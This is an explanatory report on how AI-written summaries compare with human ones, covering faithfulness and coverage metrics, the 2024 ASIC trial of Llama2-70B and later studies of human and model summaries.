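# AI Summaries Compared with Human Ones: Accuracy, Omissions and the Work They Add or Save

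## What a summary is and how its quality is measured

A summary is a short text that stands in for a longer one. Committee clerks write minutes, doctors write discharge notes, and officials condense interviews so that a colleague can make a decision without reading the transcript. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text one piece at a time, now do a good deal of this work. Two questions are whether their summaries are as good as the ones people write, and whether they still save time once somebody has checked them against the source (the document, transcript, record or recording behind the summary). A summary can save time despite its flaws, or waste time even though it is good.

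### Selecting for a reader

In *Automatic summarising* (1998), the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones defined a summary as a reduction of a source text made by selecting or generalising what is important in it. Deciding what is important is difficult because it depends on the summary's purpose, which may be to help someone find a source, preview it, remember it, decide whether to read it, or do without it. Sparck Jones therefore thought the general-purpose summary was an illusion.

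Her example is public librarians who use summaries of reviews from the literary weeklies to decide which new books to buy. A librarian needs to know which aspects of the book the reviewer discussed and whether the reviewer liked it. A student writing an essay on the same book would want the reviewer's argument, and would find the librarian's summary nearly useless. Similarly, in medicine, a note that records diagnoses and drugs correctly may leave out what the patient fears or hopes for. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* reports that LLMs did worse than people at summaries meant to capture such things, although their results on biomedical summaries were strong.

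Researchers already know all this but have been slow to act on it. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) observes that purpose gets little attention in work on automatic summaries, even though it ranks first in the field's own framework.

### Copying and rewording

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. Older programs produced these by scoring each sentence on its word statistics, position and cue phrases, then keeping the highest scorers. The result often reads badly, because a copied sentence may begin with "she" or "this" when the sentence that explained the word has been left out.

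An abstractive summary consists of new sentences. It can combine points that are pages apart and put technical material into plain words, as people usually do when they summarise, but rewording can also introduce errors. *FEQA*, a paper on testing summaries with question-answering programs, notes that extractive summaries are largely faithful because they copy the source's wording, and that factual errors become more frequent as models reword more.

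LLMs usually write abstractive summaries. The user, or software acting for the user, combines the source and a short instruction, the prompt, into one input. For example, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, placed each conversation between two markers and then asked the model to summarise the conversation above. The model splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Some models generate intermediate reasoning in the same way before the summary. This procedure doesn't require the model to list the important facts or compare the finished summary with the source, unless the prompt or the surrounding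 software adds such a step.

The software often picks tokens with some randomness, so the same model can summarise the same source differently from one run to the next. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with five runs per document at a low level of randomness. Agreement between runs about which claims to include was roughly 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The choice of content is therefore fairly stable, but a second run will not reproduce it exactly.

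### Two ratios

To score a summary in detail, researchers split it into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement. Under the annotation rules in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, a sentence reporting that Sarah presented a budget and that the team postponed a launch contains two facts, and annotators judge each with a yes or a no.

**Faithfulness** = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

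**Coverage** = important facts that the summary contains ÷ all important facts in the source

Zhou and colleagues use the same two measures but call coverage "completeness". Faithfulness is measured as a share of the summary and coverage as a share of the source, so a summary can score very well on one and badly on the other.

A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support, and it lowers the faithfulness ratio. An omission is an important fact in the source that the summary leaves out, and it lowers the coverage ratio.

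A statement in a summary can be true without being supported by the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. One program's summary dated the election to 2016. The date was right, but the article did not contain it, so the paper counts it as a hallucination. Its definition excludes paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source. *FaithBench* (2024) separates unwanted additions from those a reader would accept because common sense or general knowledge backs them, and has another category for cases on which human annotators disagree. Overgeneralisation, in which a summary states a conclusion more broadly than the source does, can be a borderline case.

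Faithfulness scores also depend on how strict the test is. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an automatic evaluator to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it, and to fail doubtful cases. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) also counts whole sentences. A sentence with four claims, one of them wrong, scores 0.75 when claims are counted but zero when sentences are. This difference alone can lead two studies to report quite different faithfulness for the same summaries.

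### A memo and two summaries

Suppose a manager writes to staff about a new payroll system, and eight facts in the memo are important:

1. The old system closes on 30 June.
2. Staff must enter their bank details in the new system.
3. The deadline for doing so is 20 June.
4. Anyone who misses the deadline will receive July's pay a week late.
5. Overtime claims for June still go through the old system.
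6. Managers must approve those claims by 25 June.
7. Payslips will arrive by email.
8. A help desk is open on weekdays.

The memo also mentions, in passing, that the supplier has its offices in Leeds.

Summary A contains five claims: facts 1, 2, 7 and 8, and that the supplier has offices in Leeds. The memo supports all five. Summary B contains eight claims. Seven are facts 1 to 7, and the eighth, that the help desk's opening hours are at the weekend, is wrong.

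| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the summary | 5 | 8 |
| Claims the memo supports | 5 | 7 |
| Important facts included, out of 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Hallucinations | 0 | 1 |
| Omissions | 4 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 5/5 = 1.0 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Coverage | 4/8 = 0.5 | 7/8 = 0.875 |

Summary A ranks above B on a count of hallucinations because it has none and B has one. But an employee who reads only A will not learn that there is a deadline. An employee who reads B may be inconvenienced by finding the help desk closed on a Saturday, but will get paid on time.

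The two ratios treat all facts as equal. If B had been right about the help desk and wrong about the deadline, it would still score 0.875 on both, but it would be a much worse summary. The ratios also don't penalise length, so a full copy of the memo would score 1.0 on both. Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues therefore add a conciseness score, which is the share of the summary's sentences that carry at least one important fact.

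Real models show the same pattern as the memo. Zhou and colleagues had 28 LLMs summarise 1,800 conversations, from customer-service chats to long meetings. GPT-5, a large OpenAI model from 2025, scored 96.4% on faithfulness and 81.7% on coverage. GPT-4o-mini, a small one from 2024, scored 96.1% and 49.7%. Judged by faithfulness alone, the two would look almost equally good, even though GPT-4o-mini left out about half of the important content. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes a public leaderboard of models' hallucination rates that the AI company Vectara has kept since 2023.

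### Who decides what is important

Coverage and omissions can be measured only after someone decides which facts belong in the summary, as someone did by drawing up the list of eight facts and leaving Leeds off it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of summaries of hospital records, formally defines an omission as a sentence in the record whose content is missing from the summary though a clinician would want it there. A checker can find hallucinations by looking up each claim in the summary, but finding omissions requires going through the whole record and judging what mattered in it.

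Researchers compile their lists of what a summary should include in different ways, and the method affects the score. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* uses minutes written by a person as the reference, so anything the minute-taker forgot does not count. Lin and colleagues trained a program on clinicians' past summaries, so a fact that clinicians habitually leave out will rarely be counted as missing. Song and colleagues prefer lists by people who know what matters in a field such as medicine or sales, but fall back on an LLM where no such list exists.

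Zhou and colleagues had an LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, propose the important facts and then review its own list. Human experts checked only the candidates the model had rejected, and restored 1,659 of them. The model alone therefore selected about 94% of the 27,631 facts on the final list, so the coverage figures above in large part measure agreement with the model. They are still useful for comparing one model with another, but are weaker evidence about what a human reader would have missed.

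Human lists of what a summary should contain are a reliable standard only in some fields. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* reports how 18 experts rated the importance of the questions that a summary might answer. For meetings, the average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation. It was 0.46 for abstracts of clinical trials and 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, which suggests that astrophysicists agree little on what a summary of those sections should contain.

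The same experiment compared the experts' ratings with what LLMs kept when they had to write short summaries. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that chose its content at random. All the models were from 2024 or earlier. The experts rated questions in the abstract, however, and might choose differently when writing a summary themselves. Still, an LLM given no instructions about the reader should not be expected to identify what the reader needs.

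### Ways of scoring

The simplest way to measure a summary's quality is to ask people to score it. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had raters score each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Scores are quick to collect, but a total can hide differences between criteria. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, the AI summaries and the doctors' summaries both had a median total of 14.0 out of 15, although the doctors' scored higher on completeness and the AI's on conciseness. A doctor taking over a patient would probably not accept a less complete summary in return for a more concise one.

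Raters can also rank summaries. In a blinded comparison, Liu and colleagues gave raters six summaries of each source, one by a person and five by LLMs, in shuffled order and without the writers' names. They used the rankings to compute win rates, the share of cases in which raters placed one writer's summary above another's. A win rate of 0.7 means that raters preferred the first writer's summary seven times in ten, but the rate doesn't measure why they preferred it. Liu and colleagues argue that an overall preference mixes up how well a summary reads with how much it contains, and a rater could easily choose Summary A over B because it is short and tidy.

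Claim-by-claim checks, the method behind the two ratios, show where a summary went wrong. They take people a long time, so many studies use an LLM judge to do them, a language model that scores or ranks summaries, despite the risk that it rates its own writing too highly. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, agreement between two human annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. The LLM judge's agreement with them ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 and was lowest on faithfulness.

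Older research relied on word overlap, usually measured with ROUGE, which counts how many words or runs of words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. A computer can do this instantly without understanding either text. Changing "staff must enter their bank details" to "staff must not enter their bank details" therefore hardly affects the score. Maynez and colleagues give an example from the London article, which reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative, had won his party's nomination. One program called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had become mayor. Its summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on single-word overlap, not far below the 50.0 for another program's summary, whose only error was calling him a former candidate.

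Song and colleagues tested ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary, on news summaries that people had already checked for errors. Three versions of ROUGE correlated with the human verdicts on faithfulness at between 0.18 and 0.38, while sentence-by-sentence checking by GPT-4 reached 0.83. Scoring by word overlap also gives no credit for details the reference left out, such as a deadline, and may mark down a summary that includes them because of the extra words.

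All these methods score the text. Sparck Jones wanted to judge a summary by what people do with it. For example, some librarians could be given a summary of a book review and others the full review, to see whether they buy the same books. She conceded that such a test would need careful sampling and perhaps a large study, because librarians also consider the price.

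## The 2024 Australian trial and the argument drawn from it

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, tested an LLM on summarising the submissions to its frequent consultations, which take staff a lot of time to read. IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* reports that ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the agency had hoped for an accurate analysis that would save "hundreds of hours of human time". The model's summaries scored far below those written by ASIC staff, and the assessors thought that using them might create work. News sites repeated that opinion, and it is the starting point for a more general argument that AI summaries take more time than they save.

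### Five submissions, ten writers, five assessors

ASIC hired Amazon Web Services (AWS) to run the trial between 15 January and 16 February 2024. AWS's report, which Going Concern's *AI Sucks at Making Regulators' Jobs Easier, For Now* quotes at length, divides the work into three phases: choosing a model, experimenting with it, and a final assessment. AWS chose Meta's Llama2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, as the most promising of the models it tried. Organisations can download Llama 2 and run it themselves. ASIC kept it offline and out of its regulatory work. The team spent only one of the five weeks improving the model and its prompts, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

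The sources were submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. A joint committee of the Australian parliament opened the inquiry in June 2023, after it came out that the accounting firm PwC had tried to profit from confidential government information about tax.

The trial probably used five submissions, though accounts differ. Cam Wilson, who worked from AWS's written report, gave that number in an article for the Australian news site Crikey. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reproduces most of the article. Graham Jefferson, who leads digital and legal transformation at ASIC, told the Senate committee about "50-odd summaries", which FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* took to mean about 50 submissions. The two figures may be compatible, since ten people summarising five submissions each would produce 50 summaries,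 but this is a guess.

The prompts told the model to focus on a submission's mentions of ASIC, its recommendations and any references to more regulation, and to include page numbers and some context. Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority did the same task from similar instructions. Like Sparck Jones's librarians, ASIC had a particular use in mind. A good general summary of a submission could still be of little use to a regulator looking for comments about itself.

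Five ASIC employees then marked the results. Landymore's *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees* reports that they read the original submissions first and saw the summaries labelled only A and B. Nobody told them that AI had written some of the summaries. They marked each summary on coherence, length, references to ASIC, references to regulation, and how well it identified recommendations.

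### The scores

The human summaries received 61 points out of 75, or 81%, and the model's received 35, or 47%. The human summaries scored higher on every criterion and every submission. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) gives the scores for three of the five criteria, each out of 15. Subtracting these from the totals leaves a combined score for the other two.

| Criterion | Maximum | Model | People | Gap |
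|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 15 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 15 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Mentions of ASIC | 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Length and references to regulation, combined | 30 | 15 | 26 | 11 |
| Total | 75 | 35 | 61 | 26 |

The model wrote almost as coherently as the staff did. It trailed them most in finding what submissions said about ASIC, which accounts for 10 of the 26 points between them. Without that criterion, people would still lead by 46 to 30 out of 60, so it doesn't explain the whole result. AWS did call finding references in a long document "notoriously hard" for this type of model, and the human writers had an advantage in recognising comments about ASIC because they worked there.

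Llama 2's small input limit may have been part of the trouble. Olsson and Kadous (2023), in *LLM-based summarization*, put it at about 4,000 tokens for the prompt and the source together. Software has to split a longer document into pieces or leave some of it out, so the model never has the whole submission as input when it selects what to include.

The staff also did poorly on conflicts of interest, scoring 8 points out of 15. The inquiry was largely about how firms that audit and advise the same clients should behave, so a reader who relied on a colleague's summary could have missed a good deal.

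These points are marks on a rubric and don't measure faithfulness or coverage. A score of 47% doesn't mean that 47% of what the model wrote was right, or that it found 47% of the important facts.

### What the assessors objected to

The assessors' comments are more informative than the totals. *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*, from interest.co.nz, quotes comments that describe several different faults.

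Some were hallucinations. One AI summary contained analysis that was not in the submission, while the human summary noted only that the submission did not refer to ASIC. Another wrongly presented legal professional privilege (the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential) as a conflict-of-interest issue, then repeated the material under references to more regulation.

Other faults were omissions. The model missed much of one submission's commentary on ASIC, including a passage on page 4 under the heading "corporate regulator". It also did not mention that a submission referred to other documents containing recommendations. One assessor expected a summary to focus on 11 key points set out in the submission but did not find that level of detail. Another complained that the summary did not bring out the firm's central point.

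The model also had trouble identifying what was important. One summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the inquiry or the submission. Another listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were part of the submission, and the assessor warned that this could cause misunderstanding. Assessors also found the writing wordy. Landymore adds that the model could not supply the page numbers it had been told to include, although AWS thought further work could fix this.

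In May, before the report was public, Longo told the Senate committee that the summaries were "bland" but not misleading. That description fits the complaints about missing nuance, but not the invented analysis or the misattributed recommendations. Information Age reported that AWS's own draft report described some of the summaries as misleading.

### How far the result reaches

The trial used only five submissions. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the gap, because if the human and AI summaries had been equally good, the human ones would have had about a 1 in 32 chance of scoring higher on all five. But the results cannot represent other kinds of work, since all five submissions came from one inquiry and were summarised for one regulator with one set of questions. The gap might have been much smaller, or larger, for meeting minutes or a patient's notes.

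There is some evidence that the task mattered. A few months before the trial, Olsson and Kadous tested the same model at Anyscale, a company that sells tools for running AI models. They had Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 summarise 28 legislative bills that interns had already summarised, and scored every summary from 1 to 5. Llama 2 came out slightly ahead of the interns. The evidence is weak because Olsson, the company's lawyer, was the only rater, and he correctly identified the writer of every summary, so the comparison was effectively unblinded. The result plausibly differs from ASIC's because Llama 2 was writing general summaries and competing with interns, whereas at ASIC it had to answer particular questions and compete with the organisation's own staff. Olsson also found a familiar fault in Llama 2's summaries, which sometimes gave a bill's introductory sections, which have no legal force,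 as much space as the sections that do.

ASIC blamed the short period of tuning for some of the model's poor performance. This is reasonable, because AWS found that specific prompts worked better than generic ones, and a longer trial would have allowed more of them. But the week of work by AWS's specialists and ASIC's own experts was still more preparation than most summaries get, since an employee who pastes a report into a chatbot and asks for a summary has usually done no tuning.

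The age of the model is a more serious limit. Meta had already replaced Llama 2 by the time the report became public in September 2024, and AWS noted that several promising models had come out during the trial. Newer models have done much better in some comparisons with people. At the Dutch hospital, for example, discharge summaries written by AI and by doctors received the same median total. The 47% is therefore not a sound estimate of what a model would score now.

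The blinding may also have failed. Three of the five assessors said they had suspected an AI trial, but they said so after learning that it was one, and it is easy to remember a suspicion once somebody has confirmed it. If the suspicions were real, they could have affected the marks, since an assessor who distrusts AI might have been harsher on a summary that sounded machine-written. Comparing the marks of the three who suspected with those of the two who did not would be an obvious check. Suspicion cannot account for everything, though, because whether the summary included the passage on page 4 is a matter of fact.

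AWS had no obvious interest in making AI look bad. It sells AI services, and although its own model competes with Meta's, a finding that a regulator's staff do better than a machine would not help sell either model.

### From one model to "AI"

ASIC gave the report to the Senate committee after Senators David Shoebridge and David Pocock pressed for it. Crikey reported in its headline that AI was "worse than humans in every way" at summarising information. Landymore went further and wrote that AI's unreliability made it unclear whether most organisations would have any practical use for it. The headline of Johnson (2024), *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task*, included an explanation that the trial had not tested.

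These headlines are also summaries, all written by people, and they overgeneralise. AWS had written about one model at one point in time, with prompts chosen for one kind of inquiry. "Every way" referred to five criteria. Wilson's article mentioned that a newer model had replaced Llama 2, and Johnson quoted AWS's caveats in full, but a reader who saw only the headlines would have been told something that AWS did not find.

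Organisations that advise regulators took a more modest lesson from the trial. The NSW Productivity and Equality Commission made it the subject of a case study, *Testing the applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2025). The Behavioural Insights Team, which prepared a set of such case studies with the commission, cites ASIC's trial in The Policymaker's *Driving regulatory reform* as an example of a small exploratory trial that helps an organisation build expertise. This fairly describes what ASIC set out to do. Jefferson called the pilot a success but made clear that ASIC did not want to use the summaries.

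ASIC itself told the Senate that the findings supported using generative AI to "augment and not replace human tasks". That conclusion is harder to defend, because the trial compared a model working alone with people working alone. It did not assess how AI could help people do their work, as the economist Emmanuelle Walkowiak pointed out to Information Age. If anything, the assessors' remarks about extra work count against giving staff these summaries as an aid.

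### The argument in three premises

The trial's evidence on working time comes from the assessors' remarks. They generally agreed that the AI summaries "could potentially create more work if used (in current state)", either because somebody would have to check the facts or because the original submission presented the information better. Nobody measured how long the work took, so this is an opinion about what would happen if ASIC adopted the system, which it never did.

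Landymore and others take the opinion as a reason to doubt that AI summaries save time at all. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI summaries contain more errors or omissions than a competent person's.
2. Readers cannot find these without returning to the source.
3. Returning to the source uses up the time saved.

Therefore, the summaries add work.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If AI summaries were as good as a colleague's, a reader who relies on the colleague without checking could rely on the AI to the same extent, however long checking would take. If the errors were obvious, like a garbled name, the reader could correct them and move on. If looking something up in the source took only a minute, the reader could check the summary and still save time.

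Even if all three premises are true, the argument has a small gap, because a summary adds work only if checking and correcting it takes longer than the time it saved. The argument also assumes that readers check the summary. Someone who passes on an AI summary without opening the source saves time, and any errors become a problem for whoever relies on it later.

The trial supports premise 1, within limits. People who had read the submissions judged that Llama2-70B made more errors and left out more than ASIC's staff did on this task. But "a competent person" covers a wide range, and the interns in Anyscale's test did no better than the same model. A trial of Llama 2 also cannot show whether the premise holds for current models.

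The trial provides much less evidence on premise 2, because the assessors read the submissions before they saw the summaries and so were never in the position of a manager who has only the summary. Their comments suggest that some faults would be easier to spot than others. Anyone can tell that a summary is wordy, and a lawyer might wonder why privilege appeared under conflicts of interest. But a summary that leaves out what page 4 says about ASIC can still read well, and nothing in it would prompt the reader to look for the missing material.

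After the writer at interest.co.nz finished the article on the trial, a newer Meta model, Llama 3.1, summarised it and got most of it right, but described Llama 2 as AWS's model. The writer thought a reader without a technical background might miss this. A reader who knows that Meta makes Llama would catch the mistake without opening the article, so whether premise 2 is true depends partly on the reader.

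Premise 3 rests only on the assessors' opinion. They knew the work, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they had not tried to do their jobs with the summaries. The two reasons they gave also imply different amounts of extra work. Checking every claim in a summary could take a long time, whereas a reader who finds the submission clearer can switch to it and lose only the few minutes spent on the summary. One assessor expected to do this, and would have found it hard to write a summary from the model's output.

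Whether an AI summary saves work also depends on what the reader would have done without it. An ASIC employee who summarises a submission has to read it first. Checking an AI summary against the whole submission requires the same reading, but the employee might have less to write if the draft is good enough to keep. A manager who would otherwise have skimmed the submission and written nothing has less to gain. To find out whether the summaries saved or added work overall, ASIC would have had to time one group of employees working with them and another working without them, and make sure that both groups' finished work was equally good.

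If the summaries had included working page numbers, a reader could have quickly looked up each claim in the submission, which would have weakened premise 3 for hallucinations. Page numbers would have helped far less with omissions, because a summary gives none for a passage it leaves out. The reader would still have had to read the submission to find the commentary on page 4.

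## Human and AI summaries of the same texts compared

The argument that AI summaries add work depends on the premise that they contain more errors or omissions than a competent person's. The ASIC trial supported this premise for one model, but three studies from 2023 did not. In two of them, raters preferred the models' summaries to the human ones, and in the third they liked both equally. A much larger study in 2026 found that people did better than models far stronger than any available in 2023. Much of the contradiction comes from differences in who wrote the human summaries and what the raters had to decide.

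### The case that the models had won

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five tasks. The models summarised single news articles, groups of related articles, dialogues and computer code, and also wrote Chinese summaries of English articles. Each task had 50 sources, all newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised the human summaries. For each task, two graduate students compared the summaries in pairs and chose the better one overall. They preferred the models' summaries to the human ones on every task.

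Annotators then checked each sentence for hallucinations and found 43 in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarising was no longer necessary, because about 70% of the 100 recent papers they examined mainly proposed a new method, and they thought LLMs had made such work pointless.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) found that raters in a blinded comparison preferred summaries by freelance writers and by an LLM equally often. The researchers hired six freelancers to summarise 100 news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. The LLM, OpenAI's Instruct Davinci, was the best of the ten they tested and summarised the same articles at the same length.

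*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts. Ten doctors compared summaries of radiology reports, patients' questions and hospital progress notes without knowing which were GPT-4's. They judged the two summaries equivalent in 45% of cases, preferred GPT-4's in 36% and preferred the expert's in 19%. GPT-4 invented information in 5% of its summaries and the experts in 12% of theirs.

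People overstate findings too when they summarise research. For example, *AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reported that the doctors preferred the AI summaries "more often than not". They actually preferred them in 36% of cases, and their most common verdict was a tie.

### Where the human summaries came from

Researchers who need thousands of reference summaries rarely pay someone to write them and instead look for published text that already resembles a summary. Zhang and colleagues describe two standard news collections built this way. In CNN/DailyMail, the reference is the list of bullet-point highlights that the website prints with an article. In XSum, it is the bold sentence that opens a BBC article, and the collection includes the article without that sentence.

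These reference texts often make poor summaries. The highlights for a Daily Mail article about a £140,000 handbag call it a "rare tote" and name two celebrity fans of Hermes, but never mention that Hermes made the bag. XSum has a worse problem because it uses a BBC article's opening sentence as the summary and removes that sentence from the source. If someone's full name appears only there, the summary contains a fact that the source no longer does. Raters gave XSum's references a faithfulness score of 0.37 out of 1 and Instruct Davinci's summaries 0.97. When the prompt included five XSum references as examples, the model's score fell to 0.77.

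Pu and colleagues built their news collections by similar methods from newer pages. Of the 151 human hallucinations they counted, 108 came from two tasks, summarising groups of news articles and summarising computer code. Most of these added information that was not in the source rather than contradicting it. On the other three tasks the counts were much closer, with 43 for the human summaries and 29 for GPT-4. The "human" summaries in Chinese were English references that Google Translate had translated and a graduate student had corrected. GPT-4 therefore beat texts that researchers had collected and labelled as summaries, which is much weaker evidence than beating a person trying to summarise the source.

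The freelancers did that, and the model's lead disappeared. Raters gave the freelancers' summaries a faithfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the old references and 0.98 for Instruct Davinci. The model probably scored high partly because it copied more, which left fewer chances for error. The passages it took from an article averaged about 12 words, compared with about two words for the freelancers.

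The medical study has a similar weakness. A radiology report has a findings section, which describes what the scan shows, and an impression section, which gives the conclusion. Van Veen and colleagues used the impression as the expert's summary of the findings. But the radiologist who wrote it had also seen the scan, and may have known the patient's history, so an impression could contain something true that the findings section left out. The study would count this as an invention. Such cases may explain some of the experts' 12%, though the experts also made plain mistakes, such as confusing left and right. One doctor who spotted an invented urinary tract infection assumed the AI had written it, but the expert had.

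GPT-4 also had some help, because the researchers chose it as the best of eight models and gave it as many examples of expert summaries as would fit, to show the expected style. Most of the sources were also very short. Radiology reports averaged between 52 and 160 tokens, depending on the collection, and patients' questions averaged 83. Only the progress notes were longer, at about 1,000 tokens. The researchers left conversations between doctors and patients out of the doctors' comparison because so many long transcripts would have been unwieldy to read. GPT-4's success is therefore good evidence about condensing a paragraph into a line or two, but weak evidence about summarizing long documents.

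### One question about overall quality

Pu and colleagues asked raters only which summary was better. A rater can judge how well a summary reads from the summary alone, but has to return to the source to find out what is missing. Someone who compares hundreds of pairs for an hourly wage may well give more weight to readability than to omissions.

Overall preference is also partly a matter of taste. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.32 on which summary contained more facts, but only 0.07 on which was better. Some raters fairly consistently preferred the freelancers and others the model, so the tie is an average of opposing preferences. One rater had also written summaries for the study and reworded heavily in them, yet preferred the model's summaries, which copied more, 57% of the time.

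In Fonseca and Cohen's *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), evaluators looked at 30 samples of human and LLM summaries of scientific papers and gave the LLMs 83% of the votes for best summary. But Fonseca and Cohen say they did not intend to show that LLM summaries are superior.

The single question cannot explain the result of the medical study, where doctors answered separate questions about completeness, correctness and conciseness, and GPT-4 still scored higher on all three. Short sources and the origin of the experts' summaries explain that result better.

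### People ahead again in 2026

Liu and colleagues retested the claim that LLMs had caught up with humans at summarizing. They used five of the strongest models available in early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two Chinese models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The human evaluation covered 1,820 sources from five collections, including EU laws in 24 languages. For each source, three raters scored the human summary and the five AI summaries on four criteria, then ranked all six.

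The raters preferred the human summaries, whose win rate against individual models ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. On the scale from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness. Those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. On conciseness, only the difference between the human summaries and Gemini's was statistically significant.

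Win rates were as high as 0.90 even though these gaps look small, because the raters had to rank six summaries without ties. A slight advantage was enough to win if it was consistent, so a win rate of 0.90 doesn't mean that the human summaries were far better.

Most of the human summaries were again texts published for another purpose. A conference talk's "summary", for instance, was the abstract of the scientific paper behind it. The models' training data might also have included some of these texts. Liu and colleagues therefore had 81 crowd workers write 120 new summaries, 24 per collection, from the same instructions as the models and without AI tools. The table compares the human lead, in points on the 5-point scale, for the published and new summaries of the same 24 sources per collection.

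| Source | Published human summary | Lead on informativeness, published → new | Lead on faithfulness, published → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | Editors' synopses | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.38 |
| Research papers | News articles about them | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.37 → 0.45 |
| Several news reports of one event | A combined summary | 0.38 → 0.44 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Videos of conference talks | Abstracts of the papers | 0.35 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
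| EU laws | Official summaries | 0.45 → 0.51 | 0.38 → 0.44 |

With the new summaries, people's lead over the models grew in every row. Liu and colleagues infer that the models had benefited from seeing the published summaries. A simpler possible explanation is that the crowd workers had read the instructions and the original writers had not. A writer who knows that a summary of a law must cover its scope and starting date will probably include both. Either way, the new summaries show that people did not win only because of something peculiar to the published texts.

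Better prompts narrowed the gap somewhat, but people stayed ahead in every condition tested. In a smaller test with 120 sources, the human win rate on informativeness was 0.75 when the prompt was a single sentence and 0.71 with the detailed instructions. It fell to 0.66 when the models first had to list the three to five most important claims and find evidence for each. Having a model check and revise its own draft lowered the human win rate on faithfulness from 0.68 to 0.64. An employee who just types "summarise this" is therefore getting a worse summary than the models can produce.

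People also used a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences than the models, and their summaries were shorter relative to the source. Shorter texts repeat fewer words, which makes their vocabulary look richer, but the difference remained when the researchers measured vocabulary in stretches of 50 words. The models followed the order of the source more closely than people did. None of these differences makes a summary better in itself. In a summary of a law, for example, repeating a defined term is safer than using a synonym.

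### How much weight the 2026 result can bear

Of the 787 people who took the qualifying test for raters, 167 passed by scoring 20 sample sources much as an expert in the field had. Liu and colleagues later dropped raters who diverged too far from the others. Agreement on each criterion was at least 0.70, far higher than in Zhang and colleagues' study, but this was partly because the raters were selected in this way. The results show what people prefer when they share an expert's idea of a good summary. This is arguably the right standard for professional work, although a single expert set it for each collection.

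The blinding may have been imperfect. The raters did not know that one of the six summaries was human, but the human summary was shorter and more varied than the other five, which resembled one another. A rater could have noticed the difference and guessed that a person wrote it, which could have raised or lowered its marks.

The scores for novels deserve less trust than the others. According to the prompt, the novels may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters, which would take most people several hours to read, but the crowd workers had two hours to read and summarise each source. The raters also needed to know the whole story to judge what a summary had left out, and some of them may have skimmed. The overall result holds without the novels, because the other four collections show similar gaps.

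Liu and colleagues attribute the earlier findings to the use of a single question about overall quality. But their own win rates also come from an overall ranking, and the human-written summaries did very well in it. Their raters gave that ranking after scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately, which probably made them look harder at content. To test the explanation properly, the researchers would have needed a second group of raters who saw the same summaries and answered only the overall question.

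### Checking claims against the source or the world

Liu and colleagues also checked the summaries with four automated methods, all of which split a summary into individual claims and look for evidence supporting them. Human summaries scored higher, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The four methods are not fully independent, because GPT-5.4 did the splitting and checking in all of them. But if GPT-5.4 is biased towards its own writing, that should have raised the models' scores.

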